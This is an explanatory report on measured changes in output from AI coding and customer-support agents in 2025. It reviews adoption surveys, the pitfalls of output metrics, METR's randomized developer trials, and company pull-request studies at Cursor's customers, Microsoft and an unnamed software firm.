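# AI agents at work in 2025: measured changes in output in software engineering and customer support

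## The forecast for 2025 and how agents' output is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. An agent asked to fix a bug opens the files, changes the code and runs the tests, rather than just explaining the fix as a chatbot might. Software developers adopted agents on a large scale during 2025, and companies also tried them in customer support and research.

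In *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the year might bring the first agents to "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". He hedged the forecast ("we may see") and gave no number. Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) still presented it to workers as a reason to brace themselves. Agents could join the workforce without changing output, since a company can give every employee an agent and still ship the same products at the same pace.

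A year later the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, judged that "none of that ended up happening". His evidence is mostly about agents meant for everyday errands. In one case ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's general-purpose agent, spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. Newport grants that agents had become good at programming, but he wrongly dates two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to "previous years". *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers, dates the launch of Claude Code to February 2025 and that of Codex to May, so the exception Newport grants arose during the year he was judging.

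A stuck drop-down menu is also weak evidence about companies' output. Software engineering and customer support are the best places to measure what changed in output in 2025, and by how much, because both leave a record of nearly every item of work.

### Assistants, synchronous agents and asynchronous agents

Much of the confusion about "AI coding tools" comes from lumping together products that work quite differently. An assistant suggests text or code while a human does the task. GitHub Copilot, which GitHub launched in June 2022, began this way: it proposed the next few lines as the developer typed, and the developer accepted or ignored them. (GitHub is the main website on which developers store code and work on it together.)

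A synchronous agent writes and edits code while the developer works alongside it. Such agents began to spread in early 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop they run. A program sends the task to a language model, which may reply with a request to use a tool, for instance to read a file or run the tests. The program runs the tool, sometimes after asking the developer for permission, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model's reply marks the task as complete.

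A developer gives an asynchronous agent a task and leaves it to work alone. GitHub released one on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue (a written description of a bug or a wanted feature), as they would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a remote machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and submits a draft for review. Claude Code and Codex can run in either mode, so whether an agent is synchronous or asynchronous depends more on how closely the developer supervises it than on the product.

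At the start of 2025, assistants were the norm. In March, the code editor Cursor still had 2.5 times as many users relying on its autocomplete as on its agents, according to Cursor usage data reported by InfoQ (2026). By early 2026, it had two agent users for every autocomplete user. These figures cover only Cursor's own customers, who are probably keener on AI than most developers.

In two surveys from the middle of 2025, most respondents reported not using agents. Google surveyed people between 13 June and 21 July for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), and 95% of respondents relied on AI. TechRepublic's *Google DORA Research* reported from the same research that 61% had never used an autonomous agent mode. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025*, 31% of some 32,000 respondents used agents at work, 14% did so daily, and 38% had no plans to start. Stack Overflow defined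 agents as software operating with "minimal to no direct human intervention", so some people who closely supervised a synchronous agent may have answered no.

Code on GitHub provides a second measure of adoption, since many coding agents leave configuration files or sign their work. Robbes and colleagues tracked these traces and found that adoption sped up at the end of February 2025, when Claude Code appeared, and again in mid-May. It slowed somewhat from September to December, then picked up sharply at the start of 2026. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the same team estimated that 15 to 19% of projects showed traces by mid-October 2025. By late February 2026 their estimate was 22 to 29%, from a sample of 128,018 projects. These are probably undercounts, because developers can switch the signatures off. But a trace doesn't mean that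 a project used agents heavily. Among projects with signed commits (recorded bundles of code changes), the median share of commits with an agent's signature was only 6.7%.

The survey closest to the end of 2025 is from January 2026, in JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026). JetBrains, which makes programming software, found that 18% of professional developers used Claude Code at work, 18% used Cursor and 3% used Codex. So by the end of 2025, synchronous agents were widely used, as assistants already were. Asynchronous agents were available and their use was growing, but probably only a minority of developers used them regularly. In April 2026, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) put agent use at 59%, but 63% of respondents still rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

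Much of the adoption came after 2025, the year Altman named. In JetBrains' survey from May to July 2026, 90% of professional developers used coding agents at least weekly. A few months' growth alone can't explain the gap between that figure and Stack Overflow's 59%. Stack Overflow's 1,100 respondents included students, executives and other people who do not write code for a living. Such sampling differences are one reason to treat any single adoption figure with care.

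### The chain of software work

Suppose a customer reports that a shop's website charges the wrong tax. A developer changes some lines of code, groups the related changes into a commit, and submits one or more commits as a pull request, a proposal to change the project's code. If a colleague reviews and accepts the proposal, someone merges it into the project, and the team later packages the new version as a release that users can install. Researchers have counted output at nearly every one of these stages, and their results depend heavily on which stage they choose.

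Lines of code are the easiest measure of output to count but the least reliable, because a good fix may delete more lines than it adds. A few very large changes can also dominate the total. In a sample of 790 commits made with Claude Code, Robbes and colleagues found a median of 70 added lines but an average of 3,743, because the largest commit added 1.6 million.

Commits come closer to a unit of work, but those made with agents tend to be larger. In data from Robbes and colleagues, the median commit made with AI help added 31 lines, compared with 11 for commits by humans alone. A team could therefore produce more code without making more commits. The mix of work also differs. New features made up 36% of the sampled Claude Code commits and routine upkeep 7%, compared with 17% and 31% in an earlier study of human commits. Part of this difference may arise because agents are most common in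 young projects, which have more features to build and less to maintain.

Companies often measure throughput, the number of items finished per person per period, in pull requests per developer per month. A pull request is at least a complete proposal, but a developer can split one change into three, and an asynchronous agent opens pull requests itself, so the number opened can rise even if reviewers reject them all. Counting only merged pull requests excludes the rejected ones, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code closely or whether the team later had to repair or undo the change.

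Most counts of agents' output leave out review because it consists of people's time. If a team can properly check twenty pull requests a week, an agent that opens forty creates a backlog. The reviewers can clear it by working longer or by reading less carefully, and a chart of merged pull requests doesn't show which they did.

Releases are the closest measure of what Altman forecast, because a release is available to users. But they are rare and therefore hard to study. Demirer and colleagues could analyse the commits of 57,377 developers who adopted GitHub's asynchronous agent, but the releases of only 7,335, because the rest had published none in the weeks before adoption. Many companies also update their websites and internal systems continuously, without numbered public releases, and a release can have no users.

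### The measures in customer support

Studies of customer support commonly call the human who answers customers an "agent", so a headline about AI raising "agent productivity" may be about people using an AI assistant rather than about AI agents. Here, "agent" always means the AI system, and "support worker" means the human. An AI agent can also talk to customers directly, as one did in an experiment at the Chinese shopping platform Taobao.

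| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | Problems that a support worker closes in an hour of work | Whether the problem stays solved, and how hard it was |
| Chat duration | Minutes from the first message to the last | Whether the chat ended with an answer or with a customer giving up |
| Retrial rate | Share of chats after which the customer makes contact again about the same issue | Customers who give up for good, or who return by a route that the company does not link to the chat |
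| Customer rating | The score a customer gives after the chat | Everyone who skips the survey; a low score may also be a protest against the refund policy |
| Escalation | Chats that the AI agent hands over to a human | Whether customers who stayed with the AI agent got help or could not find the way out |

Moving the easy chats to an AI agent can lower the first of these measures even when it saves work. Suppose a team receives 60 easy chats that take 4 minutes each and 40 hard ones that take 15. The support workers need 14 hours to handle all 100, a rate of about 7 an hour. If an AI agent takes over the easy chats and handles them well, the support workers spend 10 hours on the remaining 40. Their rate falls to 4 an hour, although they are no slower than before and the company has saved four hours of work.

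Speed and quality can also move in opposite directions. An AI agent that ends chats quickly and seldom escalates may still have a high retrial rate, meaning that many customers have to contact support again. A study that reports only one or two of these measures therefore deserves some suspicion, particularly if a company chose which ones to publish.

### How a study isolates the effect of a tool

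The cheapest way to measure agents' effect on output is to ask the people who use them. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 69% of respondents who rated the effects of agents agreed that agents had increased their productivity, but only 17% saw better collaboration in their team. These answers are useful evidence of how the tools feel to use but weak evidence of output, partly because people who tried an agent and gave it up are less likely to answer questions about its benefits.

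Nearly all the evidence on agents is affected by selection effects, biases that arise because people who adopt AI, or who join a study, differ from those who do not. Energetic developers may adopt new tools first, and a company may start its pilot with its best team. In a plain comparison of users with non-users, differences that already existed then look like effects of the tool.

A randomized trial assigns the AI to people or tasks by chance. With enough of them, the two groups are similar in everything except the tool, so a difference in results can be attributed to it. METR's trial with experienced open-source developers, which found that AI tools of early 2025 slowed them by 19%, used this design. But randomization doesn't control who agrees to take part. If the keenest users of AI refuse to join because they might have to work without it, the result will be valid for the participants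 but may be wrong for everyone else.

Most companies hand out tools without drawing lots, and researchers then often turn to difference-in-differences. This method subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that adopted the AI. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), for example, applied it to open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Suppose developers who adopt an agent go from 20 to 28 pull requests a month, while a comparison group goes from 20 to 22. The adopters gained 8. The comparison group gained 2 without the agent, so the estimated effect is:

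(28 − 20) − (22 − 20) = 6 pull requests a month

The calculation is correct only if the adopters would also have gained 2 without the agent. If they adopted it because a large project was about to begin, and the project alone would have raised their output to 25, then the agent added only 3, but the calculation still gives 6. Researchers usually check that the two groups' output moved in parallel before adoption, but that check won't detect a busy period that begins the same week the agent is adopted.

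Demirer and colleagues regard this as a real danger because developers tend to adopt coding tools when they are busy. They therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the corresponding day, and took the comparison data from exactly one year earlier. The one-year gap also helps because supposed non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately, which would raise the comparison group's output and hide part of the effect. However, anything else that changed on GitHub between the two years can affect the estimate. They also ran the same analysis on two coding tools without AI and found very small effects. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that people adopt agents for different reasons.

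The average of individual percentage gains can differ greatly from the percentage gain in total output. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. Their individual gains are 100% and 10%, which average 55%, but their combined output rises from 101 to 112, a gain of 11%. Demirer and colleagues use this example to explain why they report the average of individual gains (their footnote gives 5% instead of 11% because it divides the average gain in commits by the combined total). Their measure describes a typical developer's experience, but measuring the change in a company's output requires the change in the total.

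Many papers state effects in log points, as a change in the natural logarithm of output. A coefficient of *b* means that output is multiplied by *e*^*b*, where *e* is about 2.718. A coefficient of 0.38 gives *e*^0.38 ≈ 1.46, so output is 1.46 times what it would have been, a rise of 46%, not 38%. Reading the coefficient as a percentage is nearly right when it is small (0.05 means a rise of 5.1%), but it understates rises and overstates falls. A coefficient of −0.38 gives 0.68, a fall of 32%.

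The pull request example also works in logarithms. The adopters' output grew by a factor of 1.4, whose logarithm is 0.336, and the comparison group's by a factor of 1.1, whose logarithm is 0.095. The difference is 0.241, and *e*^0.241 ≈ 1.27, so the adopters produced 27% more than the 22 pull requests they would otherwise have reached. A paper that instead divided the gain of 6 by the starting level of 20 would report 30% from the same data. Zero has no logarithm, and some developers commit nothing in some weeks, so Demirer and colleagues instead divided each developer's weekly output by that developer's earlier average.

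## METR's trials with experienced open-source developers

METR is a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems. In the first half of 2025 it ran a randomized trial of AI coding tools on real software work, and found that AI made experienced developers slower. It began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. The new results suggested a speedup, but METR distrusts them, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

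### The first trial, February to June 2025

Earlier experiments had found large gains from AI; in one, developers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with GitHub Copilot. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles code in the models' training data. Other studies looked at real work but measured output by counting lines of code, commits or pull requests. To avoid the weaknesses of those counts, METR timed developers on real tasks they had described before learning whether they could use AI.

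METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. The developers listed bugs, features and other work that they wanted to do anyway, mostly split into tasks of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool, or none. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review.

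Most of the developers used Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used Cursor's agent in 55% of the tasks that allowed AI, so the trial tested a mixture of assistants and synchronous agents. In 16% of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings METR checked, the developer never prompted a model. The trial therefore measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI, and the effect of using it was probably somewhat larger.

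The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The average time was 34% longer with AI, but chance had given the AI group slightly harder tasks: developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log *T* = *α* + *β* · AI + *δ* · log *F*

Here *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the task was randomly assigned to allow AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast for doing the task without AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.17. METR (2026) later gave the confidence interval as +2% to +39%.

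Tasks took these developers 1.19 times as long when they could use AI, so they got about 16% less done per hour (1/1.19 ≈ 0.84). The ends of the interval correspond to losses of 2% and 28%.

The developers believed that AI made them faster. Before the tasks they forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, whose forecasts were even further off, at 39% and 38% respectively. A 20% cut in time would mean 1/0.80 = 1.25 times the output per hour, but the measured figure was 0.84. The developers therefore overestimated their hourly output with AI by nearly half (1.25/0.84 ≈ 1.49). This is a good reason to doubt self-reported gains such as those in Stack Overflow's survey.

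The developers could tell which tasks suited AI better than others, even though they misjudged whether it helped overall. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected it to help most, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they expected less help.

The 19% estimate is robust to measurement error. The slowdown was 25% when METR timed tasks from screen recordings, against 24% from developers' self-reports on the same tasks. Among developers who finished everything they had committed to, it was 21%. Some tasks had not gone through review by the end of the study, but extreme assumptions about how long their final corrections would take moved the estimate only to 14% or 23%. METR found developers using AI when it was not allowed in 3 of 54 recordings.

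The small number of developers is a more serious weakness. The regression treats the 246 tasks as independent, but they came from only 16 developers, each with their own habits and projects. The confidence interval may therefore understate the uncertainty about how other developers would have fared, and its lower end is already close to zero.

### Why the tasks took longer

METR's staff labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, reviewing the results, waiting and sitting idle. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it about 4%.

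Becker and colleagues considered twenty possible explanations for the slowdown and found some support for five. One is that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to the code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the code and starting again by hand. In preliminary tests on several of the same projects, agents working alone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but left out tests or documentation that the project required.

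The age and size of the projects probably made this worse. Developers complained that the AI edited unrelated parts of the code and lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. For instance, a model might remove an odd-looking line that a maintainer knows keeps old versions of the software working.

The developers' expertise also limited how much AI could help. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves as experienced than on tasks that were new to them. One developer, using a Git feature for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours.

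The fifth explanation, overoptimism, addresses why the slowdown persisted. Developers didn't have to use AI, so those who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped. Most kept using it because they believed it helped.

These findings are tentative. METR warns that it had too few tasks to compare subgroups reliably, and it asked about familiarity only in the second half of the study. All the projects were large and mature, so the evidence on project size comes mainly from what developers said, not from a comparison with small new projects. Their account is plausible, though, and one company that tracked its pull requests also saw weak gains in older code. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups in new projects or in code the developer doesn't know.

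Developers may also have done more work per task when they had AI, but METR found mixed evidence for this. They wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work, although a difference that large could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.16). In a later METR analysis of the ten developers in the trial who had completed tasks both with and without AI allowed, Kwa (2026) estimated that the AI-allowed tasks added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. If the extra lines were useful tests or features, the 19% slowdown overstates the loss of output, but they may just be wordier code. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were also slowed down less than the others, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the extra work explained the slowdown.

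Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. People who maintain a project in their spare time may prefer to work more slowly if it is less tiring.

### Were the developers too new to Cursor?

The most common objection to the trial is that its participants were new to the tool, since only 44% had used Cursor before. (The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* mistakenly gives 44% as the share who had never used it.) The software engineer Simon Willison, whom the newsletter quotes, thought the result mainly showed that AI-assisted development has a steep learning curve and that developers lose time while learning.

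The best example for this objection is Quentin Anthony, who, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, was the only participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience and had a speedup of 38%. Anthony did not attribute this to being a better programmer. He described using AI for the work it suited, such as writing tests and understanding unfamiliar code, and avoiding it for low-level graphics chip code, where he found models poor. He also set himself time limits, because it is hard to give up on a model that seems close to an answer. He thought other developers keep prompting in the hope of a lucky fix, or spend half an hour on social media when the reply takes only thirty seconds.

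METR had anticipated the objection and trained every participant until they could prompt Cursor's agent, accept its changes and undo them on their own project. It also sent them tips during the study. Becker and colleagues found that developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as newcomers. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of using Cursor.

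This reply rules out a learning curve of a few days, but not one of several months. Fifty hours is little more than a week of full-time work, and the only developer with more experience than that was faster with AI. One developer is weak evidence, and METR adds that heavy users may look faster with AI partly because their skills without it have faded. Kwa has since written that inexperience with AI partly explains why the developers misjudged their own speed. The safest reading of the trial is that early-2025 tools slowed down expert maintainers who knew their code very well but were still fairly new to the tools.

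### The second trial, from August 2025

Most of the work in the first trial took place in February and March 2025, when Claude Code was very new. By August, open-source developers were increasingly using agents, and METR began a second trial with a larger group. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the outcome the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

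Ten of the original developers returned and METR recruited 47 new ones, bringing the total to 57. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and younger. METR kept the basic design, in which developers described their tasks and were then randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one, but cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

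The table shows METR's reported results from both trials. A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI. The last column converts time into output per hour, where 1 is the rate without AI.

| Developers | Change in time per task | Confidence interval | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
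| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference or slowed people down a little. The returning developers' results are better evidence of change over time, since their interval overlaps the first trial's only between +2% and +9%. But only ten of the sixteen came back, and they may differ from the six who didn't. They had also had months to practise, so better tools may not explain all of the change. The new developers weren't in the first trial, so their results can't show change over time.

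Some readers nevertheless took the second trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post about these claims, says METR did not claim this. The figure is an estimate for ten people, with a wide uncertainty interval. It is also a reduction in time spent on tasks, which would correspond to 22% more output per hour.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to estimate a speedup of 6% across the whole sample. The estimate was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit from AI, and 25% for the developer who appeared to gain most. As in the first trial, developers seem to have had some idea of which tasks suited AI, so it is important to know which tasks they left out of the experiment.

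### The biases in the second trial

METR calls the new data "an unreliable signal" of how AI affects productivity, mainly because some developers chose not to take part. A growing number said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on projects of their own choosing. One developer from the first trial was torn between wanting to help and liking AI too much to give it up. The lower pay probably also made refusals more common.

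If the developers who refuse to take part are those who gain most from AI, the trial understates the average speedup. METR thinks this is likely because these developers have the highest expectations of AI. The inference is reasonable, but the first trial gives some reason for caution, since developers who expected AI to make them faster were slower with it. Some of those who refuse may just find work with AI more pleasant.

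Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had chosen not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Suppose this developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and the other two take two hours each with AI and twenty without. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI cuts the total time by 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no effect.

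This bias also makes the measured speedup smaller than the real one. The evidence for its direction is stronger, because in both trials AI did better on the tasks where developers expected it to help. However, the 36 hours saved in the example are not all extra output. Without AI, the developer might never have done the two long tasks, which may be worth far less than twenty hours of other work.

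Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If they abandoned the hardest of these tasks, the ones they finished make work without AI look faster than it is, and the trial again understates the benefit of AI.

Agents also made it harder to record how long a task took. In the first trial, developers mostly worked on one task at a time. A developer using a modern agent may start it on a task, work on something else for an hour, then spend ten minutes checking the result. Logging all 70 minutes makes the agent look slow, while logging only the last ten ignores the effect of the interruption and may make the agent look too fast. The estimate can therefore be wrong in either direction, depending on each developer's habits.

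Some developers said that they now picked tasks that suited AI. If so, the time saved on those tasks may exceed the value gained. Others said that the quality of the finished work differed with AI, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. A trial that measures only time misses such differences, so it could overstate or understate AI's benefit.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup for these developers. It adds that the missing people and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error. Based on conversations with participants, it also thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. The trial therefore gives some reason to think that AI was no longer slowing down many experienced developers by late 2025, but it doesn't give a reliable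 estimate of AI's effect on their speed by then.

### METR's later work on productivity

METR suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay to persuade developers to work without AI. Shorter experiments should also make it easier to ensure that participants follow the rules. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, instead of assigning it task by task. Developers would then have less chance to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to join, and the comparison would need more people to detect the same effect. METR could also give everyone the same task. Developers could then no longer choose their tasks, but the trial would lose the real, self-chosen work that had made the first one unusual.

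METR has since tried this last design in a form where nobody has to give up AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot measures how much better one model is than the other for this task, but not how much either adds over working without AI, which was the aim of the 2025 trials.

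The remaining options avoid experiments on people. One is to test what agents can do alone, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues did in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Another is to study records of ordinary work. METR's Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of staff using Claude Code to see whether the transcripts could set an upper limit on the productivity gain.

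METR has also returned to questionnaires, despite its own findings about them. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value (METR 2026). The two can differ because people take on tasks that AI has made quick but that matter little, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to the three questions about value were only 1.4 to 2 times.

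The median respondent estimated that in March 2025 their work was worth 1.3 times what it would have been without AI. Many of the tasks in METR's first trial date from the same month, and the developers in that trial produced less per hour with AI while believing they produced more. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) was similarly sceptical of the company's staff survey, finding that it offered little evidence about risk, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

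By July 2026, Kwa was writing that developers' preference for AI had ruled out a randomized trial. Kwa instead estimated productivity from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merged, using the formula:

*U* = *M*^*β*

The estimates use the formula *U* = *M*^*β*, where *U* is the factor by which a researcher's total output rises, *M* is the factor by which code output rises, and *β* is the share of time spent coding before AI. Anthropic reported eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, total output rose by a factor of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8, which Kwa lowers to about 2.5 to allow for less useful code. For the last quarter of 2025, Kwa puts code output at 2.5 times the old level, and the same formula gives a rise in total output of about 1.6 times. If AI code was also 1.83 times as wordy, a figure Kwa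 calls "sketchy", the result falls to about 1.2. These estimates depend heavily on what a line of code is worth, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

METR's broadest recent study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers a whole company and draws on internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

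## Pull requests inside companies that adopted coding agents

METR timed individual tasks, but companies more often count merged pull requests, which they already record. Researchers using these counts have found larger gains from AI than METR did in its trials. None of the companies assigned the tools at random, so the researchers had to separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time.

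### Cursor's customers

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago published one of the first estimates for agents in *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work* (2025), a study of companies that use the code editor Cursor. Cursor released its agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way of generating code. Sarkar compared 24 companies that had access to Cursor with 8 that did not, according to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, an issue of the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership. After the agent became the default, weekly merges at the companies with Cursor rose 39% relative to the others.

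The 39% is a difference-in-differences estimate, so it describes how much faster output grew at the companies with Cursor. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) presents it as the gap between companies that use the agent and companies that don't, which would be a much weaker comparison. The 24 companies already had Cursor, so the 39% probably reflects what the agent added to autocomplete, not the whole effect of AI.

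Although Sarkar had usage data on 86,665 developers at 1,000 companies, the estimate for merges rests on 32 companies, only 8 of them without Cursor. If those 8 count equally, one company whose merges fell by 40% after a reorganization would lower the comparison group's average by 5% and make the agent look correspondingly better. Companies may also buy a new coding tool when they are about to expand, which would inflate the estimate.

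Cursor advertises the result on its website and has since partnered with Sarkar on a second study, according to Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*. A company has little reason to publicize a disappointing result about its own product, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong. Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, was fairly cautious about the result, saying on the company's blog that no single measure yet captures the economic impact of AI on software engineering.

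Sarkar found no significant change over the following six months in how often developers reverted, or undid, merged code. According to Plushcap, a site that summarizes company blogs, the rate of bug fixes fell slightly and the average merged pull request stayed about the same size. The companies therefore don't seem to have raised their number of merged pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller ones.

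Experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often. An extra 6.6 years of experience (one standard deviation) was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate, and the pattern held after Sarkar adjusted for role, industry and seniority. With autocomplete, less experienced developers accept more. One explanation is that an agent needs clear instructions, which experienced developers are better at giving. They were slightly more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and developers who asked for a plan first accepted more of the agent's code.

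However, acceptance is a doubtful measure of skill. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, presumably not because they were better at judging it. Experienced developers may accept more code because they give the agent better instructions, but we can't tell from acceptance rates whether their output also rose more.

### Heavy and light weeks at Microsoft

Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, compared each engineer's weeks with one another instead of comparing different companies. They followed 16,223 software engineers at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and employs all three authors, for 43 weeks between February and December 2025. They counted each engineer's weekly interactions with Copilot: suggestions it made, prompts the engineer wrote and suggestions the engineer accepted.

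Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks with up to 41 interactions than in weeks with none, after adjustment for the time they spent in code editors and web browsers. The difference was 39% in weeks with 42 to 164 interactions and 40.5% in weeks with 165 or more, so it was only slightly larger in the heaviest weeks than in the middle group.

If Copilot caused the whole difference, it raised Microsoft's output by about 23% on average, not 40%. This average weights each level of use by how common it was, and about a third of the weeks had no interactions at all.

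Heilman and colleagues ruled out some other explanations fairly well. If team deadlines were driving both Copilot use and pull requests, an engineer's Copilot use would predict how many pull requests teammates completed, but it hardly did. Using Microsoft's AI in Word, Excel or Teams had no similar link with pull requests, so the pattern doesn't just reflect energetic weeks in which people use more AI of every kind. The increase was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files, which is hard to reconcile with engineers splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

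Even so, the comparison can't show whether Copilot caused the difference, because engineers choose when to use it. An engineer might spend one week adding routine features and the next hunting an obscure fault. The first week would probably produce more pull requests and more Copilot interactions than the second, even if Copilot contributed nothing. Adjusting for hours doesn't fix this, since the engineer may have spent just as long in the editor both weeks. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that easier tasks or a burst of motivation could produce their result, and that only an experiment could settle the matter. Copilot also makes many of its suggestions as the engineer types, so writing more code raises the interaction count by itself. Finally, the count combines autocomplete with other uses of Copilot, so it is poor evidence about agents in particular.

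### An order to double output

The most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized business-software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed engineers a goal of doubling engineering productivity through AI within twelve months. The officer chose to measure progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit staff spending on commercial AI tools.

The company later shared its records with He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), who reported the results in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* without naming it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers first used Cursor, then switched mostly to Claude Code around the time of the order, so they probably did most of the AI work in the study with agents rather than assistants.

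The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Staff turnover doesn't explain the rise, because the 246 developers active in both periods increased their output slightly more, to 2.15 times the earlier level. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers who had none that month, rose to 2.31 times its earlier level. The company reached its target two months early.

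Most of the increase seems to have come after 2025. Pull requests per developer grew by a factor of about 1.7 between July 2025 and April 2026, so the July level was about 1.2 times that of early 2025 (2.09/1.7 ≈ 1.23). He and colleagues date the steep company-wide rise to early 2026. By the end of 2025, developers were opening more pull requests than before the order, but probably far fewer than twice as many.

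### How much of the increase came from AI

Even before they started using AI, the early adopters opened nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues.

He and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design, comparing developers who started using AI with coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over the same months. Economists call the design staggered because the developers started in different months.

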